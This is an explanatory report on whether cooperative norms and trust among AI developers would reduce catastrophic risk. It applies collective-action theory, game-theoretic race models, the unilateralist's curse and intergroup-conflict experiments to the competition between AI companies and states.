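# Can cooperative norms make AI development safer? The evidence from studies of collective action

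## The question and the terms needed to judge it

A collective action problem is a situation in which everyone in a group would gain if all contributed to a shared end, but each member gains more by leaving the work to the others. Overfishing, air pollution and arms races are the usual examples. The race to build powerful artificial intelligence looks like another. A few companies, and the states behind them, are competing to develop the most capable systems. Any one of them can move faster by taking fewer precautions, but a disaster would hurt all of them, along with everyone else. Precautions here are steps a developer takes to make disaster less likely that also slow its work, raise its expenses or make its systems perform worse.

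Many people hope that developers would be more careful if they cared more about cooperating or trusted each other more. This is an empirical claim, and the size of the effect matters as much as its direction, because a norm could make developers a little more careful and still barely reduce the danger. The question is pressing in late 2026 because the heads of some leading AI companies now say that the field should slow down, while their companies keep competing. Most of the evidence comes from about sixty years of research outside AI on when people give up a private advantage for a common good.

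### Why a shared interest is not enough

In *The Logic of Collective Action*, the economist Mancur Olson (1965) argued that people with a common interest will not necessarily act on it, even if they all agree on the goal and on how to reach it. Social scientists had largely assumed that they would. Someone in a large group who contributes bears the full burden of her contribution but gets only a small share of the benefit. She also benefits from what others provide whether or not she contributes. So a rational member becomes a free rider, someone who takes the shared benefit without contributing to it, and since everyone can reason this way, the group may get nothing. Olson allowed two solutions for large groups, coercion or a "selective incentive", which is a reward or penalty that depends on whether the individual did her part. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom recalls that his claim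 soon became known as the "zero contribution thesis".

Three years later the ecologist Garrett Hardin gave the problem its best-known illustration, a pasture open to all. A herder who adds one more animal keeps all the proceeds from it and bears only a fraction of the damage from overgrazing. Each herder therefore keeps adding animals until the pasture is ruined. Hardin concluded that the users of a commons need mutually agreed coercion. But Ostrom won a Nobel prize in 2009 for work that, according to the encyclopedia article *Tragedy of the commons*, showed that local communities can manage without rules from above.

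How much of this carries over to AI depends partly on group size. Olson's bleak conclusion is about large groups, which he called "latent". In a "privileged" group, at least one member gains so much from the common good that it would provide it alone. In an "intermediate" group, no member gains enough to do that, but each member's conduct still makes a noticeable difference to the others. Olson thought that an intermediate group might or might not provide the good, and that it never would without some coordination. The leading AI developers are few and look most like an intermediate group, so Olson's theory leaves open whether they will provide the common good.

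Olson defined "noticeable" by what members actually know about each other under the arrangements they have, so even in a small group, members can be unable to see who is contributing. Five laboratories that hide their safety work from each other may behave more like a large group than their number suggests.

Olson also argued that unselfishness would not lead a large group to act in its common interest. Even a farmer who put other farmers' interests above his own would not cut his output to raise the price of grain, because his sacrifice would not noticeably help anyone. Olson compared such a sacrifice to trying to hold back a flood with a pail. This argument is much weaker for AI, where a single leading developer's choices can matter a great deal and good motives could therefore make a difference.

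### Two games that look alike

Game theorists simplify the problem to two players with two options each. The best-known version, the prisoner's dilemma, dates from early 1950, when Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher persuaded two colleagues to play it a hundred times in a row. The mathematician Albert Tucker then added the story about prison sentences, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* entry. The table below replaces the prisoners with two AI laboratories, A and B. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's, in arbitrary units.

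**Prisoner's dilemma**

| | B is careful | B is careless |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A is careless** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B is careful, A gets 4 by being careless and only 3 by being careful. If B is careless, A gets 1 by being careless and 0 by being careful. A gets one more point by being careless in either case, so A does not need to guess what B will do. B is in the same position, so both are careless and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by being careful. Clifton (2020) notes in *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* that scholars of international politics often model arms races this way: both sides would be better off disarmed, but neither wants to disarm while the other builds up.

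Now change one number. Suppose that being careless while the other is careful pays 2 instead of 4.

**Assurance game**

| | B is careful | B is careless |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **A is careless** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is the assurance game, also called the stag hunt after a story by Rousseau (retold in the glossary entry *Assurance Game*). Two hunters can catch a stag together or a rabbit each alone, and a hunter who goes after the stag alone will probably come home with nothing. The game has two stable outcomes (equilibria, in which neither player gains by changing course alone), and both players prefer the same one. They may fail to reach it because each doubts that the other will cooperate. If A thinks B will be careful with probability *q*, being careful is worth 3*q* to A on average and being careless is worth 2*q* + (1 − *q*), or 1 + *q*. A should therefore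 be careful whenever *q* is above one half.

Clifton calls what a player gains by defecting against a cooperative partner "greed", and what a player saves by not being the only one to cooperate "fear". Fear is 1 in both tables, but greed is 1 in the prisoner's dilemma and −1 in the assurance game. This difference in greed affects what norms and trust could do. In the assurance game, a believable promise from B to cooperate may be enough for A to cooperate too. In the prisoner's dilemma, A would still gain 1 by defecting even after believing the promise, so something has to change the payoffs or what A wants.

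### Norms, trust and institutions

In *The Rules We Live By*, the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri (2006) gives a strict definition of a social norm. A rule is a social norm in a population if enough people know that it exists and applies to the situation, and prefer to follow it on two conditions: they believe that enough others follow it, and they believe that enough others expect them to follow it and may punish them if they don't. The preference must be conditional. Bicchieri brushes her teeth whether or not anyone else does, so tooth-brushing is a habit rather than a social norm, even if everyone does it.

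Eight students who share a kitchen have a social norm of washing up if each does it because she sees the others doing it and knows they think she should. If three of them stop, the rest may well stop too. Trust is the expectation that people will cooperate when they could gain by not doing so. A student shows trust when she buys coffee for everyone and expects repayment, since the others could drink it without paying. An institution is a set of rules with some means of monitoring or enforcing them. The students have one if they write a rota, appoint someone to check it and fine anyone who skips a turn.

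The kitchen can have any one of these without the others. The fines could work even among students who don't trust each other at all. On Bicchieri's definition, a norm can exist even if nobody follows it, as long as enough students would wash up if they thought others did too. Trust and distrust both tend to confirm themselves. For example, people who expect no repayment don't lend, so they never find out whether they would have been repaid.

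Bicchieri argues that a norm can turn one game into another, which is her most useful claim for the AI question. In a prisoner's dilemma, people who follow a norm of cooperation rank mutual cooperation first, instead of cheating, and being the only cooperator last. This gives their game two equilibria, much like the assurance game. But the change lasts only while players expect others to follow the norm, and a player who discovers that they don't goes back to playing the prisoner's dilemma. A player may also not know whether her opponent follows the norm or saw a prisoner's dilemma all along, and then she has to weigh the odds.

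### Four things that "concern" can mean

People who say that AI developers need more concern for cooperation may have any of four things in mind:

- **Caring about everyone's welfare.** The developer wants other people, rivals included, to do well.
- **Willingness to cooperate if others do.** A person like this is a conditional cooperator, who contributes while others contribute and stops when they stop.
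- **Low hostility to rivals.** Models of technology races call the hostility "enmity". At 0, a team does not mind whether it or a rival succeeds safely. At 1, a rival's safe success is as bad for the team as a disaster.
- **Identifying with humanity as a whole.** The developer feels that all people belong to one group, "us", in the way that others feel about a nation.

These can occur together or separately. Bicchieri separates several of the motives by asking how different people would rank the four outcomes of a prisoner's dilemma.

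| Type of player | Best | Second | Third | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | Only the other cooperates | Both cooperate | Neither cooperates | Only the player cooperates |
| Pure altruist, facing a selfish partner | Only the player cooperates | Both cooperate | Neither cooperates | Only the other cooperates |
| Benevolent | Both cooperate | Neither cooperates | Only the player cooperates | Only the other cooperates |
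| Norm follower | Both cooperate | Neither cooperates | Only the other cooperates | Only the player cooperates |

The benevolent player and the norm follower agree about the top two outcomes, so an observer cannot tell them apart when both cooperate with a cooperative partner. Bicchieri suggests distinguishing them by telling each player that the partner will move next and must do the opposite of whatever the player does. The benevolent player should then cooperate and take the loss, if it is not too large, while the norm follower has no reason to. An AI developer that learns of a rival's shortcuts faces a similar choice, and its response depends on whether it is motivated by benevolence or by the norm.

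Caring about welfare can even increase enmity. If a developer believes that its rival would put powerful AI to terrible use, caring deeply about humanity makes the rival's victory seem close to a catastrophe. So even if a survey found warm feelings towards humanity in both companies, we could not infer from it how hard they would race each other.

Goodwill also doesn't guarantee trust in others. Bicchieri cites interviews from the early 1970s in which every Oregon landlord questioned was willing to rent to an unmarried couple, but they guessed that only half of other landlords would be. People who give blood without pay typically expect others to want money for it. Everyone in a group can be ready to cooperate and still think they are the exception. If AI developers are like those landlords, measuring each developer's own willingness to cooperate will overstate how far they would rely on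 one another. Identifying with humanity doesn't guarantee trust either, because a person can feel part of a group and still expect most of its members to free ride.

### From concern to a lower chance of disaster

Concern makes AI safer only if it changes what developers choose, those choices change the precautions they take, and the precautions lower the chance of disaster. The effects multiply, so a respectable effect at each step can still produce a small effect overall. Suppose, for illustration, that a stronger norm changes 40 percent of decisions, half of the changed decisions produce real extra precautions, and those precautions cut the danger by 20 percent where developers take them. The overall reduction is 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.2, or 4 percent. Any of the three effects could also be zero or negative.

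The typical error is to treat people's stated values as evidence of how they will behave. Bicchieri imagines a country where many people sincerely condemn bribery, the law forbids it, and bribes are everywhere. Knowing that a particular citizen condemns corruption would not tell you whether he would pay a bribe if given the chance. In a later essay, *Norms, Conventions, and the Power of Expectations*, Bicchieri (2014) reports that even convictions people acquire in childhood, such as a belief in honesty, tend to be uncorrelated with what they do. What people think their group expects is a better guide. So an AI researcher's view of what colleagues and rivals expect of her is probably better evidence of how she will act than her own view of what is right, and what she did when being careful meant giving something up is better evidence than either.

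The opposite mistake is to assume that careful conduct is caused by a norm. People in Pittsburgh wear coats in winter and expect each other to, but they wear them because it is cold. Similarly, a company may test its products thoroughly because it fears lawsuits. To tell whether a norm is responsible, one has to look at whether the company keeps testing when its rivals stop.

Cooperative choices such as signing a pledge, attending a summit or agreeing to delay a product are not in themselves precautions, because they may not make any system safer. Norms about conduct that outsiders cannot observe are especially unreliable, because people can endorse them in public and ignore them in private. People also avoid situations in which a norm would apply, without breaking it. Among the Ik, a starving group of hunter-gatherers whom the anthropologist Colin Turnbull described in 1972, a man would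 mend his leaking roof at night so that no neighbour could offer help and claim a favour in return. Similarly, a developer whose safety promises covered only major updates could avoid them by classifying a new system as a minor one. Whether a developer has taken precautions depends on what changed inside the company: the tests it ran, the people and computing power it assigned to them, and whether a bad result ever stopped anything.

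**Precautions to disaster.** If a single careless developer can cause a catastrophe that reaches everyone, a norm that nine out of ten developers follow may provide far less than nine tenths of the safety of full compliance, particularly if the tenth developer is also the fastest. The usual mistake is to judge safety by the average level of precaution. A period without disasters is also weak evidence that developers are following a norm. Bicchieri points out that people may infer from a lack of teenage pregnancies that a norm against premarital sex is holding, when the real cause is contraception. Similarly, years without an AI disaster could result from careful developers, luck, or systems that were not yet capable of causing one.

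## Modelling the race: what rivalry does to precautions

Several groups of researchers have built formal models of how much safety a developer gives up to stay ahead of its rivals. The races in these models are too simple to measure how dangerous the real one is, but researchers can use them to work out which changes should make developers more careful and how much attitudes would have to change to make a difference.

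Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, describe a race in which *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, *c*, a random number between 0 and µ with every value equally likely. Each team also chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete precautions). A team's score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. The losers' precautions do not affect the outcome.

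A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever caused it. Here *e* is the level of enmity between teams, from 0 to 1.

The number µ measures how much capability matters compared with skipping precautions. Dropping every precaution adds only 1 to a team's score. If µ is 10, the strongest team will usually be too far ahead for that to change the result. If µ is 0.1, almost any team can win by being slightly more reckless than the others.

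### When no team knows how strong it is

Armstrong and colleagues work out the equilibrium of this race. In the simplest case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. In 2013 they thought AI research was close to this case, because organisations knew their resources but not how hard the problem was.

All the teams are then in the same position, so they choose the same *s* and each wins with probability 1/*n*. Now let one team lower its safety by a tiny amount, ε.

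- Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. When it wins instead of a rival, it gets *s* on average where it would have got *s*(1 − *e*), a gain of *se*. The benefit of cutting the corner is therefore ε*se*/µ.
- It would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in those cases a disaster is now more likely by ε. The cost is ε/*n*.

In equilibrium the benefit equals the cost, so *se*/µ = 1/*n*, which gives

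*s* = µ/(*en*) when µ is below *en*, and *s* = 1 otherwise.

The chance of disaster is 1 − *s*. Precautions fall as enmity rises, because winning matters more. They also fall as the number of teams rises. Extra rivals don't change the benefit of skimping on precautions, but they make it less likely that the careless team's AI will be the one that gets built, so its carelessness adds less to the risk of disaster it faces.

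### When teams know more

Suppose next that each team knows its own capability, *x*, but not its rivals'. In equilibrium, each team chooses a safety level of *s* = *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), up to a maximum of 1, so more capable teams take more precautions. If µ is below *en* − *e* + 1, the chance of disaster is 1 − µ*n*/((*n* + 1)(*en* − *e* + 1)).

If everyone's capability is public, the leader only has to worry about the runner-up, whose capability is lower by Δ. When the leader chooses safety *s*, the runner-up can overtake it by dropping its own safety to just under *s* − Δ. The runner-up gets about *s* − Δ if it wins this way and (1 − *e*)*s* if it lets the leader win. The two are equal when *s* = Δ/*e*, so that is the most safety the leader can choose without giving the runner-up a reason to overtake. A leader that is barely ahead therefore takes almost no precautions. The chance of disaster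 is 1 − µ/(*e*(*n* + 1)) when µ is below *e*. When µ is larger, the chance is that expression plus (µ − *e*)ⁿ⁺¹/(*e*(*n* + 1)µⁿ).

Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that knowledge could make the race more dangerous. For five teams with maximum enmity and µ = 10, their formulas give a zero chance of disaster if no team knows any team's capability, including its own. The chance is about 0.5 percent if each team knows only its own capability, and 22 percent if all capabilities are public. Public knowledge is more dangerous because the leader becomes reckless whenever one rival is close behind, whereas with private knowledge a reckless team wins only if all five are weak.

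Armstrong and colleagues say developers could be encouraged to keep their capabilities secret when capability or enmity is high, but they add that secrecy can get in the way of building trust.

### What halving enmity would do

The table shows the chance of disaster at µ = 1 before and after enmity falls from 1 to 0.5, calculated for this report from the published formulas.

| What teams know | Five teams | Two teams |
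|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0.80 → 0.60 | 0.50 → 0 |
| Their own capability only | 0.83 → 0.72 | 0.67 → 0.56 |
| Everyone's capability | 0.83 → 0.67 | 0.67 → 0.42 |

Lower enmity reduces the risk of disaster in every row, but with five teams, even this very large change in attitudes leaves a disaster more likely than not. Merging teams can reduce the risk as much as making them friendlier. With no information and full enmity, going from five teams to two cuts the risk from 0.80 to 0.50, a larger reduction than halving the enmity of all five would achieve.

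Enmity, *e*, measures how much a team cares about who wins, not how selfish the team is. Two greedy companies that had agreed to split the profits would have low enmity.

Enmity is also a ratio. Armstrong and colleagues set the value of winning at 1 and of disaster at 0, so *e* is the gap between winning and losing divided by the gap between winning and disaster. Say a team values winning at 10, losing at 0 and disaster at −10. Its enmity is 10/20, or 0.5. If it comes to see disaster as far worse, at −90, its enmity falls to 10/100, or 0.1. A team can therefore become less hostile in the model's sense by taking the danger more seriously, even if it likes its rival no better.

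### Why these numbers are not forecasts

A figure like "halving enmity cuts the risk by a quarter" means almost nothing without the values of µ and *n*. Here is the no-information case again for other values, with enmity still falling from 1 to 0.5.

| | Two teams | Five teams | Ten teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| µ = 0.5 | 0.75 → 0.50 | 0.90 → 0.80 | 0.95 → 0.90 |
| µ = 1 | 0.50 → 0 | 0.80 → 0.60 | 0.90 → 0.80 |
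| µ = 2 | 0 → 0 | 0.60 → 0.20 | 0.80 → 0.60 |
| µ = 5 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0.50 → 0 |

The same change in attitudes can remove all of the risk, some of it or none. It achieves little where cutting corners nearly decides the race, because teams remain reckless despite the change. Where capability decides the race, it achieves nothing because teams are already careful. Armstrong and colleagues don't estimate µ or *e* from any real race, so we can't use their formulas to tell which row we are in.

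The model also assumes that a team with no precautions is certain to cause a disaster. If complete carelessness instead led to disaster only 10 percent of the time, redoing the derivation for five teams at µ = 1 shows that a team would gain more than it lost by cutting a corner at every level of safety, so all five would take no precautions. Halving enmity doesn't change that, and the risk stays at 10 percent. When carelessness is less likely to cause a disaster, teams have less reason to take precautions, and a moderate improvement in relations may not be enough to make them do so.

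The direction of the effect is more robust than its size. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) rebuilds the model for two states without assuming that the higher score always wins. It still finds that greater enmity never makes states more careful, whatever they know about each other.

### Luck, and tests by the losers

In the model by Emery-Xu and colleagues, a state's chance of winning depends on its lead and on how decisive the race is, measured by *m*. A state whose score is ahead by *d* wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−*md*)). A lead of 0.1 gives it a 62 percent chance when *m* is 5 and a 99 percent chance when *m* is 50. Because a small lead nearly guarantees a win in a decisive race, states have more reason to cut corners, and Emery-Xu and colleagues find that these races are usually more dangerous.

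This changes the advice about secrecy. Public knowledge can still set off a desperate contest between two states that discover they are close, but it can also lead a state that is far behind to give up. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' simulation, with µ at 1.44 and enmity at 0.9, public knowledge is safer than private knowledge until *m* reaches about 6, and more dangerous above that. As in the older model, a race in which states don't know even their own capability is never more dangerous than one with private knowledge.

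They illustrate the role of decisiveness with the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists in rival countries were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 it was much clearer how to build a bomb. The United States spent heavily on the project and later went ahead with the first test, although the physicist Edward Teller had feared that it might ignite the atmosphere.

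Emery-Xu and colleagues use the missile race of the 1950s as their case for openness. Soviet leaders boasted of a lead they didn't have, and the US Air Force privately believed in it. By 1961 the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Emery-Xu and colleagues offer one historical case for each combination of a wide or narrow gap with public or private knowledge, so the cases illustrate the theory but don't test it. The missile case is also about how many weapons were built and provides little evidence about how carefully anyone built them.

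In the basic model only the winner can cause a disaster, but real developers run risky tests along the way, including those who eventually lose. When Emery-Xu and colleagues let the loser's precautions count too, both states become less careful, because part of the benefit of each state's care goes to its rival. Safety becomes a common good of the kind that Olson thought people would leave to others. They also find that in highly decisive races, or where the loser's precautions count about as much as the winner's, the danger can reach its maximum while enmity is still low. In such a race, easing relations from bitter hostility to ordinary suspicion might reduce the danger very little.

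### How safer technology can raise the risk

In the models so far, developers choose how carefully to build a system but not whether to use it. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) analyses when states deploy a technology before they have learned how to reduce its risks. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the lagging state is not very capable, the lagging state does not deploy risky technology unless it catches up. If the rivals are very hostile and the gap is small, the lagging state deploys despite the risk, and the shared danger falls if it catches up.

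They also find that when competitors are holding back from the riskiest technologies, work that makes those technologies safer will do less good than expected, or even harm. The cause is risk compensation, or taking more risks because each one has become smaller. Imagine two states that would never use a system with more than a 10 percent chance of causing a disaster. While the chance is 15 percent, neither state deploys the system, so it endangers nobody. If researchers reduce the chance to 8 percent and one state deploys the system, the risk of disaster rises from zero to 8 percent. Reducing the chance further to 1 percent makes the system safer, but the risk is still higher than when neither state used it.

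Risk compensation happens only where developers were already showing some restraint. States so hostile that they would deploy the system at a 15 percent risk get the full benefit when researchers make it safer. Those states were in more danger all along, so this isn't an argument for hostility. But friendlier developers may lose part of the safety they gain from research by releasing more powerful systems. An analyst who counted only published safety techniques would miss this effect. It would show up when a company releases a system it had previously judged too dangerous and cites the new safeguards as its reason.

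### Reciprocity needs time

A developer might stay careful only as long as its rivals do. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) studied whether such conditional cooperation could keep a race safe in *Modelling the Safety and Surveillance of the AI Race*. Their model has a population of developers who meet in pairs and copy the strategies that earn the most. Some developers always take precautions, some never do, and conditional developers take precautions in the first round and then do whatever their rival did in the previous round.

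Careless developers move faster, by a factor that Han and colleagues also call *s*, but they risk a disaster. When the prize is only a few steps away, the whole population does better by being careful if the chance of disaster from constant carelessness is above 1 − 1/*s*. Evolution favours careful behaviour only if that chance is above 1 − 1/(3*s*). If carelessness makes developers 50 percent faster, the thresholds are 33 percent and 78 percent. Between these thresholds, carelessness spreads even though everyone would do better if all were careful.

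Adding conditional developers doesn't move either threshold. A conditional developer that finds out after one round that its rival has been careless can retaliate, but in a short race it has already fallen behind. With a 75 percent chance of disaster, careless developers made up 81 percent of the population in a short race. When the prize was very far off, the careless share was between 13 and 20 percent, depending on how easily carelessness could be detected. Conditional developers did better than unconditionally careful ones when carelessness was hard to detect.

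In the model, a disaster harms only the developer that was careless, not rivals or bystanders. The lower threshold therefore doesn't show how much carelessness society should accept if a catastrophe would harm everyone. The point about timing doesn't depend on that assumption and is more useful. A norm of "we will if you will" needs enough rounds for the second move to matter.

How long developers think the race will be also matters. Han and colleagues warn that advertising human-level AI as imminent could speed up the race and reduce precautions. In the journal version, *To Regulate or Not* (2020), they add that people who believe in a race can create one by acting on that belief.

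### More firms, and promises that rivals believe

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, look at companies that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. When the industry's fixed pool of resources is split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed, and AGI is more likely to end in catastrophe when it comes.

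They also identify a critical number of firms, above which a firm can no longer expect to gain from achieving AGI but races anyway. Dziuda explains in a summary by her university, UChicago Harris (2026), that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well take part and hope to win. A firm's decision to race therefore doesn't show that it thinks the prize is worth the danger.

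Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. Whether it also makes AGI more dangerous depends on whether the number of firms is above or below the critical number. When there are few firms, they can use extra resources to improve safety as well as speed, so limiting computing power might make AGI more dangerous.

Promises look more useful in this model than in Han's. If one firm can convincingly commit to going slower and spending more on safety, its rivals should slow down too, and all of them can end up better off. The rivals would slow down out of self-interest, so the firms don't need goodwill toward each other. But a statement of good intentions that the firm can drop next month wouldn't be a believable commitment.

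Rivals might also trade restraint for something they want. *The IAEA Solution* models a pact in which the trailing state gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The pact can hold without outside enforcement, because each side prefers keeping it to breaking it.

### Is the race a prisoner's dilemma?

Many people who think AI development can't be slowed describe it as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by building, no matter what the other does. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that any arms control agreement around superintelligence would be very unstable, because breaking out would be too easy and too tempting. The commentator Hunter Ash added that nuclear deterrence offers no model, because a country can build a nuclear weapon and keep it for retaliation, while people who fear AI think that building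 the decisive system is the same act as using it.

A philosophy teacher's 2026 post, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, argues that the type of game depends on how dangerous the technology is. In its model, two sides each choose to build or pause. If neither builds, both get 0. The winner of the race gains *W*, the loser loses the same amount, and each is equally likely to win if both build. With probability *q* the winner loses control of its AI, and then both sides lose *D*. The table gives one side's average payoff when *W* is 1 and *D* is 9.

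| | *q* = 5% | *q* = 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Only this side builds | 0.50 | −1.00 |
| Neither builds | 0 | 0 |
| Both build | −0.45 | −1.80 |
| Only the other side builds | −1.40 | −2.60 |

If the chance of disaster, *q*, is 5 percent, this is a prisoner's dilemma. At 20 percent, building alone is worse than not building, so each side would rather pause if the other does, which makes this an assurance game. The switch happens at *q* = *W*/(*W* + *D*), which is 10 percent here, where building alone is worth exactly zero. Ash had put the threshold for deterrence well above 50 percent, arguing that a rival who built in secret and kept control of its AI would win. In this model, the threshold exceeds 50 percent only if disaster is less bad than winning is good.

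The post is right that the answer depends on *q*, *W* and *D*, and that how bad it would be to lose the race doesn't affect where the prisoner's dilemma becomes an assurance game. But it moves too quickly from "this is an assurance game" to the feasibility of an agreement, because assurance games differ in how much assurance they need. With these payoffs, a side should pause only if it thinks the probability that the other will pause is above (1 − *q*)*W*/(*qD*). That threshold is 44 percent when *q* is 20 percent, and 90 percent when *q* is 11 percent. Just past the crossover, each side needs to be nearly certain that the other will pause, so cooperation is almost as hard as in the prisoner's dilemma.

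If losing the race is three times as bad as winning is good, the crossover stays at 10 percent, but the trust a side needs at *q* = 20 percent rises from 44 to 62 percent. Ash's worry about losing therefore makes agreement harder, but it doesn't turn the game into a prisoner's dilemma.

The post argues that AI leaders' own estimates of the risk should make a deal possible, since Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and Elon Musk have both put the chance of doom at 10 percent or more. Whether that is enough depends on how bad they think doom is compared with how good winning would be. At *q* = 10 percent, a leader for whom *D* is 9 times *W* must be certain that the other side will pause, while one for whom *D* is 50 times *W* needs to think a pause only 18 percent likely. A commenter on the post pointed out that someone who hopes advanced AI will save them from ageing may put a very high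 value on winning.

If the race is an assurance game, inspections that show each side what the other is doing may be enough. If it is a prisoner's dilemma, an agreement needs penalties, or the two sides must expect to deal with each other for long enough that cheating would lose them more than it gained. Evidence about the danger can also turn a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game by raising *q*, but it has to convince both sides. If one side thinks the chance of disaster is 5 percent and the other thinks it is 20 percent, the first is still in a prisoner's dilemma, and the second has good reason not to trust it.

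We can learn only a limited amount about precautions from this exchange, because its players can only build or pause. In the race that Armstrong and colleagues describe, developers choose how careful to be, and there is a single equilibrium, in which each team correctly predicts the others' behaviour. Because the teams have no false beliefs for reassurance to correct, trust helps only if it lowers enmity or makes possible an agreement to leave the equilibrium. Real developers may well think worse of each other than they should, in which case better information about a rival's precautions could help in a way this model leaves out.

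The number of developers also matters in an assurance game. If each of five developers is 90 percent likely to pause, independently of the others, each faces only a 66 percent chance that the other four will all pause.

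## Checking whether good intentions would slow the race or speed it up

Small chances of error also add up among developers who have no wish to beat each other. Suppose five laboratories have each built a similar system that is too dangerous to release. All five want what is best for everyone, but each has a 10 percent chance of wrongly judging its system safe. If they judge independently, the chance that at least one releases its system is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41 percent. With ten laboratories, it is about 65 percent.

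### One optimist is enough

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) gave this problem its name. It arises when any member of a group can take a step that affects everyone, whatever the others think. The person who judges the step most favourably then decides for the whole group, and that person is the most likely to have overestimated it. For example, many people could have brought wild rabbits to Australia in 1859. Thomas Austin, a grazier, brought some in, thinking a few would do little harm, and their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

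All the actors in the model are unselfish and unbiased. Each actor's estimate of a step's value is the true value plus a random error, and each takes the step if the estimate is above zero. If the true value is below zero by one standard deviation of the error, a lone actor wrongly goes ahead 16 percent of the time. With four actors, the chance that at least one does is about 50 percent.

These figures assume independent errors. If all five laboratories relied on the same faulty test, they would all be right or all be wrong, and the chance of a bad release would stay at 10 percent. Real developers share methods and hire each other's staff, so the true figure probably lies between 10 and 41 percent. But shared errors make agreement among the laboratories weaker evidence that a release is safe.

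Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity": people acting for the common good should become less willing to act alone, by enough to cancel the group's bias. They suggest several ways to do this:

- The actors can pool their evidence before anyone decides.
- Each can ask what she would believe if she learned that everyone else had looked at the question and said no. In one version of the model, a lone actor should act on any estimate above zero, but one of four should wait for an estimate a full standard deviation above it.
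- Each can keep her own opinion and let the group decide, for example by majority vote. In the five-laboratory example, a vote cuts the chance of a bad release from 41 percent to just under 1 percent.

Deference also blocks good ideas that most people underrate. Suppose a step is beneficial, but each of five actors independently has a 70 percent chance of thinking it harmful. If anyone may act alone, there is only a 17 percent chance that nobody takes the step. Under majority vote, there is an 84 percent chance that the group rejects it. Bostrom and colleagues raise this objection with the example of Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers although most of his peers with access to them would presumably have disapproved. They concede that it is "not at all clear" that universal conformity would have made history go better, but answer that people may remember the successes of mavericks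 better than the failures, and that earlier generations may have been too deferential for other reasons. A reply, *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, bases its argument on their concession about conformity.

The historical record is weak evidence here, because few of those mavericks could have caused harm on the scale of an AI disaster. It does show that a norm of deference should cover some acts, such as a developer releasing a system, but not others, such as an employee reporting a danger. Waiting for peers before a release delays some benefits, while waiting for them before reporting a danger may leave everyone exposed to it. Giving every laboratory a veto would also go too far, because one mistaken objector could stop a good step.

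Who votes also matters. Bostrom and colleagues point out that a vote among those able to act leaves out people who never acquired the ability because they thought the project was a bad idea. A vote among the leading AI companies would have this flaw, because it would exclude everyone who declined to start one.

### Helping one's own side and hurting the other

Generous people may also race hard if their generosity goes mostly to their own company or country. Someone who sacrifices for their group in a conflict may want to help the group, hurt its rival, or both. *“In-Group Love” and “Out-Group Hate” as Motives for Individual Participation in Intergroup Conflict* (Halevy, Bornstein and Sagiv, 2008) presents a game designed to separate the two motives.

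Two groups play, and each player receives tokens worth money, which she can keep or put into either of two pools. Contributing to either pool costs her money and benefits her group, but one pool also takes money from the other group. Suppose a token is worth 2 to a player who keeps it, and contributing it gives 1 to each of her group's three members. Contributing then leaves her 1 worse off and her group as a whole 1 better off. If she uses the harmful pool, each of the three rivals also loses 1. Both pools benefit her own group equally, so a player who chooses the harmful one presumably wants the rivals to do worse.

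Few players contributed to the harmful pool when they could help their group without it. Contributions to it were about 30 percent when it was the only way to help the group, but about 6 percent when players also had the harmless pool. Adding the harmless pool also raised total contributions. Results were similar in a later experiment, even after the groups had spent several rounds with only the harmful pool.

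The groups in those experiments were artificial and had no history. Weisel and Böhm (2015), in *“Ingroup love” and “outgroup hate” in intergroup conflict between natural groups*, repeated the game with 395 fans of four German football clubs, who each decided what to do with €40. This time 23 percent chose the harmful pool, and fans were no more likely to choose it against their club's bitterest rival than against other fans of their own club.

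Weisel and Böhm also tested a version in which players could contribute to a pool that helped only their own group or, at the same cost, to one that helped both groups. Overall, 35 percent of the fans withheld this free help from the other group, and 60 percent did so against their bitterest rivals. A second study involved 1,550 students who supported mainstream political parties, some of whom faced supporters of a far-right party. Of those who contributed anything in the helping version, 85 percent withheld the free help.

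Only six of the fans were paid, so each €40 decision was worth about 60 cents on average, and acting out of spite cost them little. The fans also came largely from club forums and fan clubs, where loyalties are strong. Still, *Individuals prefer to harm their own group* similarly reports that Americans and Britons with firm views on divisive issues would rather damage their own side than support the opposing one. On this evidence, an AI company is much more likely to withhold a useful safety technique from a rival it despises than to sabotage that rival's work.

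But loyalty can harm others even without spite. When the only pool was the harmful one, 58 percent of the fans still contributed to it. A race with one winner resembles that version of the game, because whatever helps one side win makes the other lose. Engineers who would never harm a competitor may still speed up the race by working hard for their employer.

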